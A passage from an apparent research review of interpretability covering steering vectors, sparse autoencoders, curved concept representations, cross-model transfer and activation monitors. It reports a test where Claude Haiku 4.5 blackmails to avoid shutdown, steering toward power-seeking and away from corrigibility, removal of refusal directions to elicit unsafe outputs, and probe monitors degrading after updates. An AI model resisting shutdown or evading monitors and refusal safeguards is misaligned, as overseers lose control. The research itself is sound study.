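| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means gets more than twice the steering score. This would be expected if probes and steering vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.92 but its steering score fell slightly, to 0.16.

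Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the autoencoders' features had been poorly labeled. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange forum posts, and kept the best matches. On several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*.

The title of Jørgensen and Hansen's paper states that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but prompting still did better. The comparison also isn't direct, because they chose their own concepts and adjusted the steering strength for each one. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, which suggests that some of these concepts were easier. But the gap between features and prompting nearly closed on the rating for the concept alone, and better labels would explain that better than easier concepts would. They describe feature steering as "controlled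 damage" and recommend it for research more than for products.

An average score can also hide failures on individual inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a common type of steering vector moved behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a difference-of-means vector, which averages the differences between many pairs of examples, steers more reliably when those differences point in similar directions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between steering success and the distance between the two groups of examples.

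Side effects limit how strongly one can steer a model. In *AxBench*, stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. In a 2024 study of 29 features related to social bias and politics, Anthropic found a single range of strengths within which steering with any of the features preserved Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on a broad knowledge test. But a knowledge test wouldn't detect every kind of harm. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector from a narrow task can cause misbehaviour well beyond that task.

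### Which features steer?

Two features can have almost the same description but different effects. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a Claude model what colour grass is. Two features for "green" were active on the same word, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

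The features differed in which later features they influence. The inactive-seeming feature fed into features for colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's. Feature descriptions are usually based on the texts that activate a feature and the words it directly promotes, so they can miss its effects through later layers.

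To test whether these connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the promoted words and the later features. The improvement is modest, and ten groups give only a rough estimate of its size.

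The same problem came up in a test of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one of them made the model commit blackmail when strengthened. That feature influenced later features about acting on desperation, while the others influenced features about discussing it. An auditor who monitored all of them equally would get many alerts from conversations that only mention desperation.

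### What can a summary of the cloud contribute?

None of these interventions can start from a similarity score, a barcode or an estimated dimension alone. Rotating all the activations leaves a barcode unchanged, so any rule for turning barcodes into steering vectors would return the same vector before and after the rotation, even though the correct vector rotates with the activations. Only a vector of zeros would be correct for every rotation. *Topological Steering* (2026) brings persistent homology into work on steering, but the standard steering vector it describes is still the displacement between two average activations, which no barcode contains.

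Researchers could calculate how each activation would have to move to change a summary of the cloud of activations. This would give a separate shift for each activation, but it wouldn't show how those shifts would affect the model's answers.

Researchers can intervene with a direction and measure a coordinate-free summary, such as CKA, the barcode or the estimated dimension, before and after. If they steer by adding the same vector to every activation, they have to measure the summary in later layers, because shifting the whole cloud of activations leaves all three summaries unchanged at the layer where they add the vector.

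Projecting out a direction changes the cloud, but the size of the change depends more on the direction's variance than on its importance. In the invented example with sentences about Germany, France, eggs and flour, removing the coordinate that separates the two countries left CKA at 0.97, while removing the one that separates countries from cooking lowered it to 0.24. *Geometric Stability* (2026) found the same pattern in larger artificial representations. Removing the leading principal component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27, while adding slight noise to the minor components left it above 0.999.

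*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested the similarity scores themselves. It removed more and more of the smallest principal components from ten BERT models and checked whether each score tracked the loss in probe accuracy. CKA tracked this loss much less closely than canonical correlation or Procrustes distance did. Because probes measure what information can be read from a model, a score could pass this test without tracking what the model uses.

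The most direct evidence comes from work described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Researchers modified several layers until the CKA between them reached values chosen in advance, and the network's function hardly changed. The network's behaviour therefore does not depend on a particular CKA score.

Researchers could test barcodes and dimension estimates in a similar way. They could remove a direction that matters for some behaviour, separately remove random directions with the same effect on the size of the activations, and compare the barcodes and dimension estimates in later layers. If only removing the direction that matters changed both the barcode and the behaviour, the barcode would be a useful sign that something important had happened. This wouldn't show that the change in the barcode caused the change in behaviour, because removing the direction could have changed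 each separately.

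## What if a concept is a curve rather than a direction?

Most of the interventions so far act along a single direction, which suits a concept that can only be stronger or weaker. Days of the week are different because they form a cycle. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. If the days were evenly spaced, each would be about 51 degrees further round than the one before.

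| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A probe along the first coordinate gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Any other single direction also projects the circle onto a line and mixes days from its two halves, so recovering the order takes two directions. Persistent homology detects the circle without recording which day is at which point. The barcode for these seven points has one long bar for a loop, from distance 0.87 to 1.95, and it would be the same if Monday and Thursday swapped places.

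### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circle without choosing a concept in advance. They grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. They also scored each group by whether it could be split into simpler features. A map of places splits into latitude and longitude because the two can vary independently. A circle can't be split this way because its first coordinate limits the second to two values. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circle for days ranked 9th on this score, years of the 20th century 15th and months 28th.

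To test whether models use the circle, they asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. They trained a probe with two outputs to place day number k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position, replacing the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The circle is therefore enough to tell later layers which day the question mentions. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly.

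A model with such a circle could add three days by rotating 154 degrees. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that holds the sum into a plain addition problem, the model answered 14 or 114 in over 60% of cases and never named a month. The model has computed the sum by layer 18, but the circle for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

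The two studies are compatible, because Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token that names the day, before the addition. The model does the addition using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and relies on 28 neurons that it also uses for hours and ordinary sums. So the weekday circle stores a day, but we can't tell from its shape how the model calculates.

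### Counting characters in a line

Many texts have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts them must determine when to start a new line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), which on its own could suggest that the model represents the count as a direction.

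Gurnee and colleagues noticed ten dictionary features that were each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Only the count changes along the curve, but it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variance.

They tested in two ways whether the model uses the curve. First, they removed the subspace containing the curve and, as a control, random subspaces of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace greatly harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Second, they used a prompt in which the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the subspace's six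 dimensions.

There are good reasons for a model to use a curve here. Placing 150 counts along a straight line would either crowd them together or require very long vectors at one end. A curve also makes it easier to compare the count i with the line width k. If both were on a straight line, their dot product would be i × k, which is 2,000 for 40 characters in a line of 50 and also for 20 characters in a line of 100. If both are on a circle, at angles proportional to i and k, their dot product is

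cos(a(i − k))

where a is the angle per character, so it depends only on the number of characters left. Attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar. They rotate one curve relative to the other so that the match is best shortly before the end of the line. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but several heads with different rotations can tell these cases apart.

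*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studies a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tunes the model towards a helix, so the shape may also be useful as a training target.

### Why do such shapes form?

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to the text that models learn from. How often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so January and March occur together as often as May and July. A table of these frequencies looks the same if every month moves forward by one, and the main patterns in such a table are waves that run around the year. A simple model that learns word vectors from the table keeps the strongest patterns. If these are the slowest cosine and sine waves, each month lies on a circle.

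Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embedding models and found that the predictions also match large language models. The shape remained when they removed all sentences in which two months occur together. They attribute this to a hidden variable that influences many words at once. For months, the variable could be the season, since words such as "snow" also contain information about the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models represent the positions of celestial objects on a sphere.

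If the theory is right, a model can learn a circular representation simply because its training text has a symmetry, so finding a clear circle is weak evidence that the model uses it.

### How dictionaries break up a curve

A sparse autoencoder must rebuild a curve from straight directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this, as does *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by their company, Goodfire. The table applies them to the idealised weekday circle.

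| Type | Possible features | Active on Tuesday | What one feature seems to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering | Seven, one per day | "Tuesday" | A single day |
| Compact capture | Two, which act as coordinates | Both, at 1.62 and 1.78 | Strongest on Monday, weaker on Tuesday and Sunday |
| Dilution | Many, which overlap | "Tuesday", "weekday" and "early in the week" | A day or a part of the week |

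Feature strengths can't be negative, so the compact version adds 1 to each coordinate and the decoder's constant subtracts it. In experiments with artificial shapes, which type occurred depended on how many features the autoencoder could use at once. Very few features led to shattering, an intermediate number to compact capture, and many to dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained autoencoders of five designs and counted the features needed to rebuild each curve. The count was always well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies. For the curve of calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

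A person who reads these features one at a time can get every description right and still miss the curve. For temperature, one feature is described as "Cold weather and its effects" and another concerns extreme heat. Neither description shows that the two features are ends of one scale, or which features lie between them. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves help explain this, since there are many ways to divide up a curve. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from curves.

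To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by when they are active. They fitted a model that gives each pair of features a positive number if the two tend to occur together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each feature is. This recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. Grouping by cosine similarity worked poorly in their tests, although Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle that way. Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

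### From a loop to a test of its use

The two families of tool can be used together to study a curve. Topology or intrinsic dimension can suggest that a loop or surface exists, a fitted subspace can locate it, and an intervention can test whether the model uses it. The weekday circle shows how this would work and where it can go wrong.

The first step is to collect activations for sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days in turn. The rest of the sentence strongly affects these activations. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a day and found that activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this scatter came from the context, which moves all seven days together. When they put each of the seven days in turn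 into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius. A barcode computed without this correction could easily miss the loop.

Averaging over sentences gives one point per day of the week, and the barcode of these seven points should contain one long bar. The two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension would not help here, because it needs points spread at random along the curve. If the days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, each has two equally close neighbours, so every distance ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the estimated dimension is infinite.

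The next step is to find the plane that contains the loop and work out where each day lies on the loop. With labels, the two-output probe of Engels and colleagues does both. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) connects this step to topology more directly. Its method counts the loops in a cloud of points, then picks the angles that go around those loops from a list of candidates with known meanings. On artificial data, it found one loop in a noisy circle and two in a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

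The intervention then moves an activation from one day's position to another's to test whether the answer changes to match. A push of the same size in a random plane is a suitable control. If the model uses a continuous circle, positions between the days should also be meaningful, but the weekday circle fails this test.

Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might also encode the time of day. But moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved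 activations towards the circle's centre, so it didn't fill the gaps between days either.

The model therefore seems to have seven separate states that lie in a circle, and the arcs between them come from the researchers' curve fitting. A barcode can't show this, because seven points are enough to produce the loop. Days are unusually discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

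Engels and colleagues found their first clue in dictionary features, not topology, and so did Gurnee and colleagues. The full sequence of steps is therefore a reasonable proposal rather than a description of how they made these discoveries.

### Steering along a curve

Suppose we want to move an activation gradually from Monday to Thursday. Halfway along the straight line, it is at (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle and far from every day. Halfway along the arc, it is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

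Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve. With t running from 0 to 1, the paths are

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

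They did the same for the model's output probabilities, and measured how far each steered output was from the curve of normal outputs. Lower scores are better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path was 2.8 times better. Along it, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, while on the straight path it jumped from one day to a distant one. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the curve improves only what happens in between and doesn't help someone who just wants the model to answer "Thursday". Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the same prompts at layer 2, the change came in steps rather than smoothly.

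For a concept without known endpoints, the steering vector can depend on where an activation already is. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, estimates an activation's position z on a learned curve γ and adds

v = γ(z + α) − γ(z)

where α is the steering strength. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, this reduces to αw, the ordinary steering vector.

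In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried curved steering on behaviours that matter for safety. Their method computes principal components from squares, cubes and products of an activation's coordinates, takes a straight step in that space, and translates the result back to the original activation space. The table gives the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

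| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Llama-3.2-1B: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

The curved method did better than the straight vector in seven of the eight comparisons, but the straight vector hardly changed anything in Phi, which may mean that it was a weak baseline there. The results on written answers were mixed. In Llama, the straight vector raised a rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, while the curved method raised it by only 26.

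### Are deception and harmfulness curved?

A curved method can steer better because it is more flexible, even if the concept isn't a curve, so Raval and colleagues also measured curvature directly. They compressed activations into a smaller space and divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance in the compressed space. The ratio was often far from 1 and differed between power-seeking and corrigibility. But the two distances can be on different scales. For example, if translating back from the compressed space doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even for a flat surface.

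*Beyond Liars' Bench* added products of coordinates to a deception probe, which lets the probe allow for curvature, and tested it on four kinds of lie. Compared with the linear probe, the average AUC fell from 0.47 to 0.42 in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and rose from 0.49 to 0.54 in Gemma 2 27B. All of these scores are close to chance, so they are little help in determining the shape of the representation. Linear probes trained separately on each kind of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, averaged 0.93 in the Mistral model. This result suggests several directions more than a single curve that a linear probe can't fit.

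*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) ran a similar comparison for social bias, with 300 examples in each of 72 settings. One type of nonlinear probe never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC, and the other beat it by more than that in four settings. With so few examples, the extra flexibility mostly fitted noise. But a successful linear probe doesn't rule out a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) points out that straight boundaries can separate groups that lie along a curved surface. For example, a linear probe works well on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is represented as a curve.

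Other work finds that safety-relevant concepts are more complicated than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction it sampled affects refusal. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that paraphrasing a question or adding noise to activations flips deceptive answers more easily than honest ones, and suggests that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of the space. Neither result shows that these concepts are curved, since a cone and a narrow region can both be flat.

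None of these studies varies deception by known amounts, traces a curve and changes the model's behaviour by moving along it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. The main obstacle is that deception has no obvious equivalent of the count. Researchers could try to grade answers by how misleading they are, from full honesty through omission and exaggeration to fabrication. But in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the best of these three kinds of deception for training a probe varied with the test and the layer, so they may not form a single scale.

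## Does a direction or a monitor carry over to another model?

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both place the days of the week on a circle, and a researcher can compare the barcodes of the two circles directly. But a vector that moves an activation from Monday to Thursday in Mistral won't do the same in Llama, because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared independently developed models of equal width and found that their activations for the same texts had an average cosine similarity below 0.05.

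### Relating two spaces

The most common method runs the same texts through both models and fits an affine map,

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text, M is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The fit minimises

sum over texts of ‖M h_A + b − h_B‖² + λ‖M‖²

where a larger λ keeps the entries of M small. If X and Y contain the centred activations of models A and B, with one text per row, the solution is

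M = ((XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY)ᵀ

The texts need no labels. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so researchers often use only the activation at the end of each text.

A steering vector v in model A becomes Mv in model B, without the constant b, because moving h_A to h_A + v changes the mapped activation from M h_A + b to M h_A + b + Mv. Suppose the first number in model B is the second number in model A plus 5, and the second number in B is twice the first number in A. The steering vector (1, 0) then becomes (0, 2). *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) also adds b to the mapped vector. In this example, that would give (5, 2), which mostly changes the first number in B, when the steering vector should change only the second.

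Moving a probe w from model A to model B requires a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, because the probe scores B's activations as if they came from A. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore uses Nᵀw as the probe for model B. In the example, the probe (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.5). The constant w · c shifts the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

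Stitching tests a map between two models' activations. The first model processes a text up to some layer, the map translates the activations, and the second model finishes the computation. Lower prediction loss indicates a better map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters.

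| Starts in | Finishes in | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9B | 2.36 |
| 2B | 2B | 2.52 |
| 9B | 2B | 2.73 |
| 2B | 9B | 3.28 |

An affine map therefore preserves much of the information the small model uses, but the large model performs worse with the small model's activations than the small model does alone. Chen and colleagues also transferred a sparse autoencoder from a small Pythia model to a larger one. It worked poorly without further training, but training a new autoencoder from that starting point saved 30–50% of the compute.

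A third method needs no fitted map. It describes each input by a list of its similarities to a fixed set of anchor inputs. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, attribute the method to Moschella and others, who call these lists relative representations. In the report's first example, with the Germany and egg sentences as anchors, the cosine similarities of the France sentence are (0.96, 0.55). The same anchors also give two similarities in another model, so a probe trained on such lists in one model can be used on lists from the other. An uneven stretch changes cosine similarities, so the method works best when the two spaces differ by little more than a rotation. Steering would also require turning a list of similarities back into an activation.

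### Steering a large model with a small one

Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps on ten million tokens of general text, adding chat conversations for instruction-tuned models. They then used vectors from Gemma-2-2B to steer Gemma-2-9B. A vector for removing refusals worked as well as one found in the larger model, and it also worked in the opposite direction. But they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

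On a series of multiple-choice tasks, the large model's preferences under the transferred vector correlated strongly with those under its own vector. This correlation is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because both sets of preferences come from the same model answering the same questions and would correlate even if neither vector had much effect.

Chen and colleagues used the same pair of models to change the language of a response. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

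Other results were more discouraging. Bello and colleagues mention a study by Oozeer and others, from about the same time, of refusal and backdoor removal in models of up to 3 billion parameters. It had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear one. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Syed in which a misalignment direction, carried across four model families, changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal in which the success rate was 71.0% with vectors carried over from another model, 68.0% with the models' own vectors and 65.7% at baseline. The models' own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so this test can't show much about transfer.

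### The texts behind the map

Armstrong and colleagues offer the best explanation of why transfer sometimes fails. They carried three tools between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and varied the texts used to fit the map. Adding the refusal direction should make a model refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction picks an answer to a multiple-choice question, and the sentiment probe classifies reviews. For the first two, they measured

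recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of own tool − effect of no tool)

If a model refuses 80% of harmless requests with its own direction, 40% with a direction carried over from another model, and 0% with no direction, recovery is 50%. ARC and TruthfulQA are sets of questions.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
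|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and texts like the tool's | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Only texts like the tool's | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |

Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions was enough for the refusal direction to carry over. With the larger set of added requests, a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered a 70-billion-parameter one as well as the larger model's own direction did. Random directions recovered at most 1%.

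The formula for the fit explains this pattern. The fit keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the tool along each principal direction of the texts' activations, where s is the sum of the squared activations along that direction. Suppose λ is 1 and the tool is (1, 1). If s is 99 along the first direction and 0 along the second, the map carries over only (0.99, 0). Mathematics problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so fitting a map on them gives little information about where to send a refusal direction.

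The researchers call the share of the tool's length that remains after this step its coverage, which is 0.70 in the example. Carried refusal directions recovered 99% on average when coverage was at least 0.95, but only 4% when it was below 0.8.

How well the fitting data covers a behaviour may explain part of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Ten million tokens of varied text and chat probably cover refusal better than a few thousand ordinary questions. But coverage doesn't easily explain the negative results of Oozeer and others. They fitted their maps on each task's own data, which worked well for Armstrong and colleagues. The type of behaviour or the details of the fit may have mattered instead.

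Successful transfer doesn't always save work. A researcher can compute a refusal direction directly in the new model from the same 16 requests of each kind, and that direction recovers 97%. Transfer is more useful when labels are scarce. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one trained on 10 labelled reviews in the new model.

Probes may also transfer more reliably than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on neutral text, then used them to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. Probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's AUC above chance, while steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons, but part of the gap arises because AUC changes little near its maximum. On a scale that corrects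 for this, the probe was ahead in 9. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so adding similar texts to the fitting data might have helped both tools.

### Why some attacks transfer

Attackers have long known that an input designed to fool one model often fools another. Gupta and colleagues asked why such attacks transfer between models when they alter text, but had failed to transfer when they altered images given to models that process both images and text. They distinguish attacks in data space, which change the input, from attacks in representation space, which change the activations.

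Their explanation uses two networks that give identical outputs but store their activations in different coordinates. Changing the input affects both networks equally, but adding the same vector to their activations doesn't. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the vector that most harms one network typically has about 1% of that effect on the other, and is as likely to help as to harm.

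The experiments supported this. Attacks on pixels transferred between ten image networks that differed only in their random seed, but attacks on activations mostly didn't. For language models, the researchers optimised vectors to replace word embeddings in the model's input. These vectors rarely transferred between independent models, but often did between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model at different stages of fine-tuning. Image attacks on language models behave like attacks in representation space because a separate component, which differs between models, turns the images into vectors.

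Different coordinates give a model little protection from an attacker who can fit a map between its activations and another model's. When Armstrong and colleagues removed refusal directions carried over from other models, a safety classifier flagged 33–54% of responses to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 6–8% for the unmodified models. However, the attack requires access to the target's activations, and anyone with that access could find the direction in the target without a second model.

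### Does similarity predict transfer?

A high CKA score between two models doesn't show a safety team that a vector from one will work in the other without a map, because CKA ignores rotations. Gupta and colleagues found CKA scores from about 0.4 to 0.99 between independent models whose activations had almost no cosine similarity. They used only 100 texts, so chance may have raised some of the scores.

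Similarity is a better guide to how well a map will fit. Armstrong and colleagues found that linear maps tended to be more accurate between models with more similar rankings of the distances between texts, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.67 between similarity and accuracy. But a map that is accurate on average can still miss the direction a tool needs. For the same models, recovery of refusal ranged from 2% to 102% depending on which texts were used to fit the map, so no single score for a pair of models could have predicted it.

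A test of the map itself worked better. It replaces a model's activations with ones mapped from another model and measures how much the first model's predictions change. For maps fitted on ordinary questions, choosing the source model that caused the smallest change raised recovery of refusal from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

CKA worked poorly for a related task, choosing which layers to connect. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, transferred hallucination probes across 42 ordered pairs of models. When they mapped smaller models to larger ones, weighting layers by CKA gave an AUC of 0.60. Matching layers at the same relative depth gave 0.66, and learning the weights from the activations gave 0.69. One possible reason is that CKA is high for many neighbouring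 layers at once, which spreads the weights too widely. None of these studies directly tests whether CKA predicts how well a probe or steering vector transfers across pairs of models.

### Monitors after an update

Developers often update a model without replacing its monitors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. After quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, it fell that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantised. About one in seven probes had an AUC below 0.70 after fine-tuning.

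The table gives median changes across all updates. Detection is the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false alarm rate, and a large drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

| What the probe detects | Change in AUC | Change in detection | Cases with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
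| Unsafe requests among harmless look-alikes | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

A small change in AUC can thus hide a large loss at the false alarm rates a monitor needs. A deployed monitor could do even worse, because its old threshold may no longer give 1% false alarms.

The information had usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this met the lenient criterion of recovering half of the lost AUC, and it typically recovered more. Probes for personal information returned to their pre-update AUC of about 0.86.

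Before fine-tuning, developers can store the old model's activations on a fixed set of prompts. They can then refit the map quickly afterwards, but they still need labelled examples from the new version to check that the monitor works.

Duan's updates were small changes to two small models. A successor trained from scratch would need a full map between different spaces, as in the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues. Suitable texts for that map are easy to find for refusal but may not be for strategic deception, because researchers have no real examples from which to collect activations. Even a perfect map would carry over a probe's faults, such as detecting disobedience instead of lying.
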